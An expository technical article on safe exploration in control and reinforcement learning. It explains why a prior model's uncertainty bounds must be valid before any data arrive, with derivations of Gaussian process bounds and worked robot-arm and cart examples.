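# Safe exploration from a prior model: why the uncertainty bounds must hold before any data is collected

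## What is safe exploration, and what does a prior model contribute?

Safe exploration means learning how a physical system behaves by acting on it, without ever letting it cross its safety limits. The problem arises in control engineering, robotics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Some errors are too harmful to learn from. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which would almost certainly crash if it explored at random. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) adds the tuning of controllers on real machines and the automated adjustment of deep brain stimulation, where an error harms a patient.

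A controller that is not allowed to learn by causing disasters has to predict them, so it needs some knowledge of the system before it starts. A prior model provides this knowledge as a best guess at how the system behaves and a stated uncertainty about that guess.

### A robot arm with an unknown payload

In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) simulate a robot arm with three joints that has just picked up a load of unknown weight. The arm's state x contains six numbers, the angle and turning speed of each joint. The input u contains the torques that the three motors apply. The dynamics are the function f that gives the next state from the current state and input. The safe region is the set of states that the arm must never leave; here, the joints must stay within their angle and speed limits, and the hand must stay clear of two spherical obstacles.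 A policy is a rule that assigns an input to every state.

Exploration means choosing inputs at least partly to gain information. In the simulation, the arm first makes short movements that end in a region where a simple controller can hold it steady. Each movement yields data about the load. The arm moves toward its goal only when the planned path is safe for every load that the data have not ruled out.

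The same terms apply to tuning a controller, where each trial runs the machine with one choice of parameters. The safe region is then the set of parameters that keep a measured quantity, such as performance, above a threshold. Bayesian optimization searches for the best parameters using a statistical model of the results so far. It is called safe Bayesian optimization when every trial must keep that quantity above the threshold.

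Engineers rarely start from nothing. Berkenkamp and colleagues, like Lew and colleagues, split the dynamics into a known part h and an unknown part g. With a random disturbance ε added, as in the arm simulation, the next state is

$$x_{t+1} = h(x_t, u_t) + g(x_t, u_t) + \varepsilon_t .$$

The known part, h, comes from physics. For the arm, it is the equations of motion with a nominal mass of 2 kg for each link and some velocity-dependent forces left out. The unknown part, g, consists of those omitted forces and the effect of the true masses, which may be anywhere between 1.75 and 2.25 kg, differing from the nominal ones. Everything that follows concerns g, because if g were known, only an ordinary control problem would remain.

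### Noise and ignorance

The arm's next state is uncertain for two reasons. Small disturbances push the arm about at random, which is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. The weight of the load is fixed for the whole run but unknown to the controller, which is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), more data can in principle reduce ignorance but not noise, and the border between them depends on the model. For example, changes in friction caused by joint temperature count as noise in a model that leaves temperature out, but a richer model could learn them.

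The difference matters for safety because random pushes partly cancel over time, whereas a wrong mass produces an error in the same direction at every step. Lew and colleagues measured the effect in 2020 with a simulated robot that floats on a plane and carries a payload. The total mass lay anywhere between 25 and 60 kg, and the nominal model assumed 35 kg. They compared their method with one that accounted for noise but not for uncertainty about the payload. In 250 randomized runs with low noise, their method met every requirement, including reaching the goal, 93.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the other method, which avoided the obstacles in only 39.6% of runs. More recently, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Yip and Herbert, 2026) also treats both sources of uncertainty together, using the examples of a rover that skids over ground it has not seen and a household robot that pushes unfamiliar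 objects around a pantry.

Even when data can reduce ignorance "in principle", it has to come from the right place. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two locations and a hidden coin flip that determines the outcome at one of them and has no effect at the other. One observation at the affected location removes the uncertainty about the coin, but no number of observations at the unaffected location reduces it. Young writes about prediction in general, but the example fits safe exploration closely, because the place where a measurement would settle the matter may be one the controller cannot yet enter. The controller must then rely on the prior model's assumption about how behaviour in visited places relates to behaviour in unvisited ones.

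### Three forms of prior

The plainest prior is a set of possible models. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a simulator with predictions μ₀ and a cap u on the gap between simulator and reality (u is not the control input in this formula). The possible dynamics are then

$$\mathcal{F}_0 = \{\tilde f : |\tilde f - \mu_0| \le u\}.$$

For the arm, the set might contain every arm whose links weigh between 1.75 and 2.25 kg. The arms in the set are not ranked by likelihood, and the controller has to be safe for all of them. In robust control, an older branch of control engineering, engineers likewise look for one controller that copes with every disturbance within bounds fixed in advance, as Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Learning in Robotics*.

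A distribution over parameters also specifies how likely different values are. Lew and colleagues write each component of g as a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top \phi(x,u)$. The features φ come from a neural network trained on simulated systems with randomized masses and inertias, and the weights θ follow a normal distribution. Cutting this distribution off at a chosen probability level leaves a region of plausible weights, which again gives a set of possible dynamics. Whatever form the prior takes, the set of dynamics it allows is the initial uncertainty set.

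A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. It gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation at every point, and the function values at any finite set of points jointly follow a normal distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify the GP before any data arrive. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the dynamics with a GP whose known prior mean serves as h. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) applies the GP to the remainder g for the same purpose.

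Write z for a pair of state and input, and suppose that the prior mean of g is zero. After n noisy measurements $y_n$ of one component of g, with noise variance λ, the prediction and its variance are

$$\mu_n(z) = k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \lambda I)^{-1} y_n ,$$

$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \lambda I)^{-1} k_n(z).$$

Here $K_n$ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured points, $k_n(z)$ lists the kernel values between z and each measured point, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance begins at its prior value k(z,z), and data can only reduce it. Jakkala, Wakulicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* that this variance depends only on where the measurements were taken and on the settings of the kernel. The measured values $y_n$ do not appear in the formula, so measurements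 that contradict the model leave the standard deviation as small as measurements that confirm it, unless someone changes the kernel.

The kernel k(z,z′) states how strongly the function's values at two points are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(z,z') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The prior's variance s² sets how far the function may differ from the mean. The lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly the function may change, so with a long lengthscale a measurement also reduces uncertainty at distant points. The same single noise-free measurement at distance 0.5 from z reduces the standard deviation at z to 47% of its prior value if ℓ = 1 and to 25% if ℓ = 2. Practitioners usually fit s and ℓ by maximizing the likelihood of the measurements under the model, as Jakkala and colleagues describe, but this system has no measurements before its first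 action.

The same kernel also allows a description without probabilities. One can build functions as weighted sums of kernel bumps, $f = \sum_i \alpha_i k(\cdot, z_i)$, and measure the complexity of each function by its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates. The squared norm is $\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j k(z_i, z_j)$. The norm is large when the function takes large values or varies more sharply than the kernel leads one to expect. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) show in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that, with noise-free data, the standard deviation of the GP equals the largest error its prediction can make for any function of norm 1. For a function of norm 5, the error can be five times as large. Many safety proofs therefore assume a known upper limit B on the norm.

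"The function is a random draw from this GP" and "the function has a bounded norm under this kernel" are different assumptions. Kanagawa and colleagues note that when the kernel's RKHS has infinite dimension, a random draw from the GP has probability zero of belonging to it, though under suitable conditions the draw belongs to a slightly larger space. Safe Bayesian optimization usually adopts the norm assumption because, as Fiedler and colleagues explain, the machine being optimized is fixed and only the measurement noise is random.

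### Valid, calibrated and sharp

We can derive an uncertainty bound from any of these priors, meaning an upper and a lower limit meant to contain the true function between them. For a GP, the limits are usually the mean plus and minus a multiple β of the standard deviation. A bound is valid if it contains the true function with at least the stated probability.

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) uses the statistical term "calibrated" for a forecast whose 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time over many predictions. For safety, the only danger is that intervals contain the truth less often than the stated rate, so safe exploration research calls a model calibrated if its intervals contain the truth at least that often. An overconfident model has intervals that are too narrow and miss the truth more often than stated.

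Sharpness is the narrowness of the intervals. A controller needs narrow intervals because hardly any movement is provably safe if the load could weigh anything from nothing to a tonne. But narrow intervals are useful only if they are calibrated. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) compares three models that predict the temperature at which a material loses its magnetism. The sharpest, a random forest, was poorly calibrated, so its apparent precision was no advantage.

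Calibration is an average, so good calibration can hide dangerous errors. If 90% of loads are light, an arm model whose 90% intervals are right for every light load and wrong for every heavy one can have a perfect overall record. Berkenkamp and colleagues require much more when they assume a "well-calibrated model". With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small risk chosen by the user, the true dynamics must lie within the bound for every state, every input and every number of measurements n ≥ 0, including n = 0, when the model is only the prior.

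### Every point and every step at once

The bounds must hold at all states together, even though the arm will visit only a few of them, because the controller selects which ones it visits. Suppose a bound is right at each of 1,000 candidate actions with probability 99%. On average, it is then wrong at ten of them. A planner that looks for the most ambitious action it can certify as safe will tend to find one where the bound is too optimistic. Protecting against this selection requires a joint guarantee, which covers all points together, rather than a pointwise guarantee, which holds for each point separately.

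In symbols, the two guarantees differ only in where "for all" appears. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* writes its GP bound as a probability that holds for each x separately, but its safety condition must hold for all times together, so the bound as written does not imply the safety condition. The argument needs a joint bound, and the standard scaling factors the paper refers to do come from joint results. Fiedler and colleagues put "for all" inside the probability, so that with probability at least 1 − δ the limits must contain the function at all inputs and all times.

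The same issue arises over time as over space. Lew and colleagues simulate the arm in steps of 50 milliseconds, or 1,200 steps a minute. Suppose a controller keeps each step safe with probability 99.9%, and failures at different steps are independent. The middle columns below show what this implies for the whole run. The last column gives the failure probability allowed at each step to keep the whole run's failure probability below 10%. It is based on Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this rule to divide a total risk budget among individual constraints.

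| Length of run | Steps | Chance of at least one violation at 0.1% per step | Allowance per step for 10% in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 seconds | 200 | 18% | 0.05% |
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 70% | 0.008% |
| 1 hour | 72,000 | practically certain | 0.00014% |

When nobody knows in advance how long the task will take, no fixed allowance per step is small enough.

It is reasonable to treat noise as independent from step to step, but this is a poor assumption for errors caused by unknown parameters. A model with the wrong payload, for example, is wrong at every step. Lew and colleagues use this correlation to keep risk from accumulating with each step. They construct a set of parameters that contains the true ones at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, and they plan only movements that are safe for every member of the set and for every disturbance within known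 limits. If the set contains the true parameters, every step is safe, so the risk for the whole run is at most δ, however long the run is. If the set does not contain them, the guarantee no longer holds for any part of the run.

### When failure is not an option, and when it is

Applications differ in how much failure they can tolerate. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that must hold with certainty, those that must hold with a given probability, and soft constraints that the controller only has an incentive to respect. They define the probabilistic constraints for each time step, so these give a pointwise guarantee with the weakness just described. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends strict constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions in traffic or voltage limits in power systems. Soft constraints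 are enough in simulation, or where the system can recover from a small overshoot.

Fiedler and colleagues use "hard safety" to mean that no violation may occur at any time during the run, although the guarantee itself may hold only with high probability. They point out that hard safety rules out a tuning phase. An engineer cannot try a narrow bound, watch it fail and widen it, because the failure is the event to be prevented. In other settings, a crash may only waste a trial. A robot that falls onto a mat can try again, and a few falls may be worthwhile if bolder exploration leads to a better policy. Wendl and colleagues take a position in between. They allow some unsafe behaviour but limit its expected amount in every episode of learning, including the first.

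Hard safety makes the start of the run especially important. At n = 0 the GP formulas reduce to the prior mean and the prior variance k(z,z), so every number in them comes from the designer's assumptions. Most methods also require an initial safe set, which contains states or parameters known to be safe before exploration. Many add a fallback policy, a controller trusted to keep the system safe whenever the exploring controller cannot be certified. These aids are not always independent of the prior. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest designing the initial policy from the known model h, because most models are accurate close to the operating point, but they warn that this policy is not safe elsewhere. Eventually the arm has to make a first movement whose outcome it has never observed, with no data from this arm with this load to support that choice.

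## Why can later data not repair a prior that is wrong at the start?

A controller with a wrong prior model gets data about the true system from every movement, but it may take its first dangerous action before it has any data that could have warned against it. Also, a common way of learning from data only removes models from the initial uncertainty set, so it cannot recover the true model if that set excluded it.

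In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (2020), Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues proposed a formulation that makes both problems easy to see, and they extended it in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023).

### Learning by elimination

The system in this formulation follows $x_{t+1} = f_\star(x_t)$, where $f_\star$ is the true dynamics. There is no separate input, so the equation can describe a robot under a fixed policy. The experimenter chooses a starting state, lets the system run for T steps and records the trajectory, which must stay inside the safe region S. The prior is an initial uncertainty set $U_0$. After k trajectories, the set of remaining models is

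$$U_k = \{ f \in U_0 : f \text{ reproduces all } k \text{ observed trajectories} \}.$$

For a single model f, let $S^T(f)$ be the set of starting states from which f keeps the system inside S for T steps. Any member of $U_k$ might be the true one, so the experimenter may start only from states that are safe under all of them:

$$S_k^T = \bigcap_{f \in U_k} S^T(f).$$

With k = 0 this formula gives an initial safe set, which here follows entirely from the prior.

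Each new trajectory adds a condition that models must meet, so $U_{k+1} \subseteq U_k$. With fewer models to guard against, the set of safe starts can only grow. If $f_\star$ is in $U_0$, it stays in every later set because it reproduces its own trajectories, and every start in $S_k^T$ is safe. But data can't add models, so if $f_\star$ is missing from $U_0$, it is missing from every later set too. The experimenter then guards only against false models, and more data can only reduce their number.

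The data may even eliminate the last model, leaving $U_k$ empty. The condition "safe under every model in $U_k$" then holds for every state in S, because any statement about all members of an empty set is true. A program that applied the formula would therefore certify all of S, even though the data had refuted the whole prior. To prevent this, an implementation needs a separate test for an empty $U_k$. The theory does not need this test because it assumes that $f_\star$ is in $U_0$.

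Control engineers call this kind of elimination set-membership estimation. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019) uses it for systems with disturbances of limited size, and proves that each new parameter set lies inside the previous one and contains the true parameters, but only under its starting assumptions. Recent work keeps the same structure. The controller in *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) must satisfy the constraints for every parameter still in the set, and *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) shrinks a set of possible nonlinear dynamics while enlarging the safe set.

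### Starting from no assumption

Putting every conceivable function into $U_0$ would guarantee that it includes the true one. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that safe learning would then be impossible, because for any starting state some function in $U_0$ leads straight out of the safe region.

Knowing the general form of the dynamics does not help by itself. Suppose the engineer knows that the system is linear, $x_{t+1} = A_\star x_t$, and that $A_\star$ has rank one, so all its outputs lie on a single line. For any non-zero start $x$ and any target $y$, the rank-one matrix $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$ sends $x$ to $y$, and $y$ may be unsafe. Knowing that only one entry of the matrix is non-zero does not help either, if that entry can have any size and the safe region is bounded. The only safe start is then $x = 0$, which every matrix maps to itself, so the engineer learns nothing there. A limit on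 the size of the entries can make other starts safe.

Infinite trajectories place stricter requirements on $U_0$. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if the safe region is bounded and the set of safe starting states has positive volume, then $U_0$ must be bounded too. It also cannot contain any matrix with an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, because such a matrix makes the trajectory from almost every starting state grow without limit.

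Researchers in reinforcement learning have reached the same conclusion. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) studies decision processes whose transitions and constraints are unknown. Without further assumptions, a learner can find out that an action is unsafe only by trying it at least once. The paper's algorithm therefore allows some violations and guarantees that the share of unsafe episodes falls toward zero.

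Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, allow no constraint violations, so they require an initial set of actions that are safe in every situation under every constraint function the learner considers possible. They also prove that, even with such a set, no safe algorithm can bring its average loss down to that of the best safe action when safe actions reveal too little about the constraint.

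*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* places two requirements on the prior. It must contain the true dynamics, and it must be informative enough to certify at least one policy as safe, with some margin, for all the dynamics it contains. Widening the prior makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

### Linear systems: at most n measurements, or a proof that none will do

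For linear systems, Ahmadi and colleagues can determine exactly whether a prior is informative enough. They describe the safe region by linear limits $h_i^\top x \le d_i$ and the initial uncertainty set by linear inequalities on the entries of the matrix. A start x is safe for one step if x itself is in S and Ax is in S for every matrix A in $U_k$. That is an infinite number of conditions, but for each limit only the worst matrix matters:

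$$\max_{A \in U_k} h_i^\top A x \le d_i .$$

For a fixed x, finding the worst matrix is a linear program, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. Its dual is a minimization problem with the same optimal value. Any admissible solution of the dual gives an upper limit on the worst case, so the experimenter only needs to find one whose value is at most $d_i$. The experimenter can search for this solution and x at the same time, because all the conditions are jointly linear in x and the dual variables. The result is one linear program that describes the set of safe starts exactly.

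The algorithm repeatedly solves this program to find the safe start that minimizes a given objective function over states. It measures where the system goes from there and adds the result to the constraints on A. If the start is a linear combination of earlier ones, linearity already determines its outcome, so the algorithm moves it slightly toward a safe state that is independent of them. After n independent starts in a system with n state variables, the measurements determine A completely.

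If no independent safe start exists and more than one matrix remains, the algorithm declares safe learning impossible. The experimenter can already calculate the outcome of every start that is still safe, so measuring it eliminates no model and makes no new start safe. No other algorithm could do better from the same prior. If safe learning is possible, n measurements are enough. When the true matrix lies in the interior of $U_0$, even an experimenter who ignores safety needs n, so safety does not increase the number of measurements.

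A small example shows how much correct data can add to a valid prior. A system has two state variables, both of which must stay between 1 and 3, and each step multiplies the state by an unknown 2×2 matrix. Under the prior, the diagonal entries of the matrix lie between 1 and 2 and the others between 0 and 1. Only the start (1, 1) is safe for all these matrices. The true system sends it to (1, 2), which determines the top row of the matrix and shows that the bottom row sums to 2. Before this measurement, a start at (2, 1) could have led as far as (5, 4). That start is now known to be safe, and measuring there determines the bottom row.

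In a larger example from the same work, the system has four states, each limited to values between −1 and 1, and all 16 entries of the matrix lie between −4 and 4. At first, a starting state is safe only if the absolute values of its coordinates add up to at most 0.25. The algorithm recovered the true matrix in four steps, and it did so in all 100 random variants as well. Its total cost in the original example was −1.64, where lower is better. A plan fixed in advance would have had a cost of −1, and no method could have gone below −2.23, even with knowledge of the matrix.

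These matrices were all drawn from inside $U_0$, so the results show only what is possible when the prior is valid. If an entry in the first column had been 6, the certified start (0.25, 0, 0, 0) would have sent one coordinate to 1.5.

### One unknown number

The effect of a wrong prior is easiest to follow in a system with a single unknown. Let a cart move along a line according to

$$x' = x + bu + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.05,$$

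where x is its position, x′ its next position, u the motor command and w a disturbance. The cart starts at 0 and must stay within |x| ≤ 1. The true strength of the motor is b = 2, which the controller does not know. To keep the arithmetic simple, w happens to be 0 in every step that the cart actually takes, although the controller must allow for any value up to 0.05.

If the prior's upper bound on b is $b_{\max}$, the controller can certify commands to the right only up to $u = (1 - 0.05 - x)/b_{\max}$. After the step, the measurement restricts b to the interval from $(x' - x - 0.05)/u$ to $(x' - x + 0.05)/u$. The controller keeps the part of this interval that lies within the prior's bounds.

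| Prior for b | First command | Cart lands at | Values of b that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 (wrong) | 0.633, the largest certified | 1.27 | none |
| 0.5 to 2.5 (valid) | 0.38, the largest certified | 0.76 | about 1.87 to 2.13 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 (wrong) | 0.08, a timid choice | 0.16 | 1.375 to 1.5 |
| no limit | 0, the only one certified | 0 | all |

In the first row, the measurement shows that b lies between 1.92 and 2.08, which refutes the prior, but it comes too late to prevent the accident.

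The valid prior makes the first step shorter, but the data then allow a larger command. Back at 0, the controller could certify a command of 0.446 instead of 0.38, close to the 0.475 it could use if it knew b exactly.

The timid controller with the wrong prior gets the most misleading result. Its measurement alone would allow any b from 1.375 to 2.625, which includes the true value, but the prior excludes everything above 1.5. This leaves an interval one eighth as wide as the one before the measurement, and it still excludes the true value. From its new position at 0.16, the controller can certify a command of 0.527, which takes the cart to 1.21.

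A first command between 0.1 and 0.5 would have exposed the wrong prior without an accident. But the safety rule does not favor such a command, because 0.633 is equally safe under the prior. Even if the data had refuted the prior harmlessly, elimination would have left an empty set, so someone would have had to supply a new prior from elsewhere.

With no limit on b, any nonzero command might push the cart out of bounds. The zero command gives no information about b, so the controller never learns enough to use any other command. Staying at zero is not safe for long either, since disturbances that all push the same way could carry the cart out of bounds on the 21st step.

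Knowing a safe action would break this deadlock. Suppose the engineer knows from some other source that a command of 0.4 at position 0 never takes the cart out of bounds. Then 0.4b + 0.05 cannot exceed 1 and 0.4b − 0.05 cannot fall below −1, so b must lie between −2.375 and 2.375. Knowing a safe action therefore amounts to having a prior about the dynamics. Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm uses this knowledge in the same way, first discarding every constraint function under which one of the initial actions would be unsafe.

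*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) assumes "no prior model of the system dynamics or safety function", but it still depends on known initial sets for safe operation and for resetting the system, and on the assumption that the dynamics vary regularly. If any of these assumptions is false, the guarantee fails just as it does with a wrong range for b.

### How the model and the feasible zone limit each other

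In the cart example, one measurement gives information about every other command, because a command's effect is proportional to its size. In a nonlinear system, a measurement of one command gives no information about the others unless the prior specifies how their effects are related. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) analyse the consequences in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*.

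Their prior is an uncertain model $\hat f$, which assigns a set of possible next states to each state and input. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues, they require the model to be well calibrated, but with certainty instead of probability 1 − δ, so $f(x,u) \in \hat f(x,u)$ must hold for every state x and input u.

A feasible zone is a set of state-input pairs. Its states all satisfy the constraints, and for each pair, every next state possible under the model is also a state in the zone, so the controller always has a permitted input. If the model is well-calibrated, a controller that stays in the zone is safe forever.

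The controller may collect data only inside the zone, so the zone limits how accurate the model can become. The model also limits the zone, because a pair is excluded if even one of its possible next states is dangerous. Yang and colleagues prove that once the controller has reached the largest zone its model allows, the zone can grow only if the model becomes more precise somewhere outside it. Since all the data come from inside the zone, the controller needs some assumption that lets it use them to learn about what lies outside.

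The algorithm uses Lipschitz continuity, so the next states for two pairs can differ by at most L times the distance between the pairs. It alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and removing every next state that contradicts the data from that zone or the limit L. Like $U_k$, the sets of possible next states only shrink, while the zone only grows. Exploration ends at an equilibrium, where the zone and the model can no longer improve each other.

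In simulations with grids of states, the algorithm violated no constraint. It found all of the theoretically largest zone for a simple cart-like system, 96% of it for a vehicle steering around an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. How far exploration went depended heavily on the prior. The cart-like system has a true Lipschitz constant of 1.73, and its starting model was exact in a small region around the resting point.

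| Change to the prior for the cart-like system | Share of the largest zone found |
|---|---|
| None (L = 1.73) | 100% |
| L = 1.90 | 100% |
| L = 2.00 | 1.08% |
| Exact region reduced to radius 1 | 0.44% |
| Exact region reduced to the resting point alone | 0.04% |

All these priors were valid, so the failures only stopped exploration and caused no harm. Yang and colleagues centred the initial sets on the true next states and never set L below its true value. The absence of violations therefore confirms the theory under its own assumptions but does not show what happens when the prior is wrong.

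An L that is too small is more dangerous than one that is too large, because the algorithm may then delete the true next state from the model. The cart with the wrong prior has this defect, since the upper limit on b is the Lipschitz constant with respect to the command, and the prior sets it at 1.5 instead of 2. Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate of L and lowering it until exploration gives a reasonable result, but never going below the true value. This is hard to do when the true value is unknown, because an engineer has an incentive to lower L until the zone begins to grow and gets no warning when the estimate drops too far.

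### When a wrong prior does no harm

To say that the bounds "must" hold before any data arrive is to make a claim about the guarantee. An individual run may well stay safe with a wrong prior. Yang and colleagues describe when this happens. Let G(x,u) measure danger. It is 0 if the controller can avoid a violation forever after taking input u in state x, even in the worst case the model allows, and it is larger the sooner a violation could occur. They argue that safety survives if, for every state and input,

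$$\max_{\tilde x' \in \hat f(x,u)} \min_{u'} G(\tilde x',u') \;\ge\; \min_{u'} G(f(x,u),u') .$$

The worst next state that the model predicts must be at least as dangerous as the real next state. A well-calibrated model always meets this condition, because the real next state is among those it predicts. A wrong model can also meet it, as long as its errors overstate the danger.

Some errors in the prior are harmless. Suppose the cart's motor is weaker than the prior allows, with b = 0.3 when the prior's range is 0.5 to 1.5. The command of 0.633 then takes the cart only to 0.19, and the measurement shows that the prior is wrong without any damage. An error can also be harmless because the system stays far from its limits. If the true b is 2 but the motor cannot deliver a command above 0.4, the first step takes the cart no further than 0.85, even with the worst disturbance.

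However, whether a weak or a strong motor is safer depends on the manoeuvre. The weak motor made the first step harmless, but it can fail to bring the cart back from the limit. If the cart is at x = 1 and the controller steers back with u = −0.1, the prior implies that the cart will land between 0.80 and 1.00. With b = 0.3 and the largest outward disturbance, it lands at 1.02, which is past the limit.

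An engineer cannot verify the condition in advance either, because its right-hand side contains the true dynamics f. The condition must also hold again after every update, because an update can remove the pessimistic predictions that kept the controller safe. A record of safe steps is weak evidence that the prior is valid, because the timid controller's first step was also safe and its measurement agreed with the prior.

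## How does the prior enter the bounds computed from data?

Elimination treats the prior as a hard set of models, so no measurement can add a model that the set left out. Most learning controllers instead use regression, which computes an estimate and a width around it. Enough data can move the estimate far from where the prior placed it, but the prior stays in the formula for the width. Two derivations show where it appears, the first for GPs and the second for the learned features that Lew and colleagues use for their robot arm.

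### The bound before any data

Let f be an unknown function, such as one component of the unknown part g of the dynamics, and let the prior mean be zero. If f belongs to the RKHS of the kernel k, its value at z equals its inner product with the kernel bump centred at z, so f(z) = ⟨f, k(·,z)⟩. An inner product is at most the product of the two norms (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and the norm of the bump is √k(z,z). Hence

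$$|f(z)| \le \|f\|_k \sqrt{k(z,z)} \le B\sqrt{k(z,z)} .$$

This bound uses no measurements, because the designer supplies both the kernel and B. If k(z,z) = 1 and B = 2, the controller relies on f lying between −2 and 2 everywhere. If f were instead 5k(·,z₀), it would have norm 5 and equal 5 at z₀, so the upper bound of 2 would be too low by 3 at that point before the first action.

### A prior term and a noise term

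Suppose that t measurements have arrived, each equal to the true value plus noise ε. The sharpest early treatment comes from research on bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown pay-offs. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, insert the measurements into the formula for the GP mean and split the error in two:

$$\mu_t(z) - f(z) = \underbrace{k_t(z)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\varepsilon_{1:t}}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{k_t(z)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1} f_{1:t} - f(z)}_{\text{prior}} .$$

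Here $f_{1:t}$ lists the true values at the measured points. The second part would remain even if every measurement were exact, because the regression pulls its estimate toward the prior mean and estimates values between measurements. Its size is at most $\|f\|_k\,\sigma_t(z)$, and therefore at most $B\sigma_t(z)$. This is the no-data bound with the current standard deviation in place of the initial one.

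The noise part is harder to limit, because the controller chooses each new point in the light of earlier results. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, solved this for a finite number of features by measuring the accumulated noise relative to the information gathered. Chowdhury and Gopalan extended the idea to kernels. For simplicity, let λ = 1 and let the noise have tails no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution. For any fixed function h, the quantity

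$$M_t(h) = \exp\!\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{t} \varepsilon_s h(z_s) - \tfrac12 \sum_{s=1}^{t} h(z_s)^2\Big)$$

then has an expected value of at most 1, however the controller picks its points. Averaging over functions h drawn from the GP preserves this property and gives

$$M_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\det(I+K_t)}}\exp\!\Big(\tfrac12\,\varepsilon_{1:t}^\top (I+K_t^{-1})^{-1}\varepsilon_{1:t}\Big).$$

A non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives a bound on the weighted noise, and a further argument extends the bound to all t at once. The random functions h are only a device in the proof, where f itself is fixed.

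Adding the two parts gives the standard form of the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all z and all t together,

$$|f(z)-\mu_t(z)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(z), \qquad \beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\big) + 2\ln\tfrac1\delta}\; .$$

R limits how heavy the noise can be, and normal noise with standard deviation R is within this limit. The regression setting λ need not match the true noise variance. At t = 0 the formula still includes an allowance for noise, but the derivation shows that this is unnecessary. There is no noise without measurements, so $B\sigma_0(z)$ is enough.

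More data make $\sigma_t$ smaller, but B still multiplies it. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) shows the effect with noisy measurements on a grid. Doubling the assumed norm limit from 1,200 to 2,400 widened the average gap between the upper and lower GP bounds from 1,090 to 2,158. With the paper's own method, which finds the bounds by optimization and needs a hard limit on the noise, the gap widened only from 20.3 to 24.4. With a hard noise limit, each measurement directly restricts the function's value at that point, whatever the function's norm.

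### Successive versions of β

The formula above took more than a decade to reach the safe exploration literature. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, gave the first version. They used B for a limit on the squared norm and wrote the width as $\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma$. With B as a limit on the norm itself, their factor is

$$\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)} .$$

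The maximum information gain $\gamma_t$ is the largest value that ½ ln det(I + K/λ) can reach for any choice of t points. Chowdhury and Gopalan reduced the factor to

$$B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_t + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)} .$$

*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) then replaced the worst-case $\gamma_t$ with the determinant for the points actually measured. The version displayed earlier is slightly tighter. Fiedler and colleagues derived it in 2024 from a doctoral thesis, *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems* (Abbasi-Yadkori, 2012), and said that machine learning researchers had seldom used the thesis's result.

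For example, suppose B = 2, R = λ = 1 and δ = 5%, and ten measurements lie so far apart that they are uncorrelated under the kernel. The 2009 factor is then about 400, the 2017 factor 5.9 and the thesis version 5.6. If all ten measurements were at the same point, the thesis version would fall to 4.9, while the 2017 factor would stay at 5.9. B adds 2 to both the 2017 and thesis factors, but only about 0.01 to the 2009 factor, because there it is under the square root with a much larger noise term.

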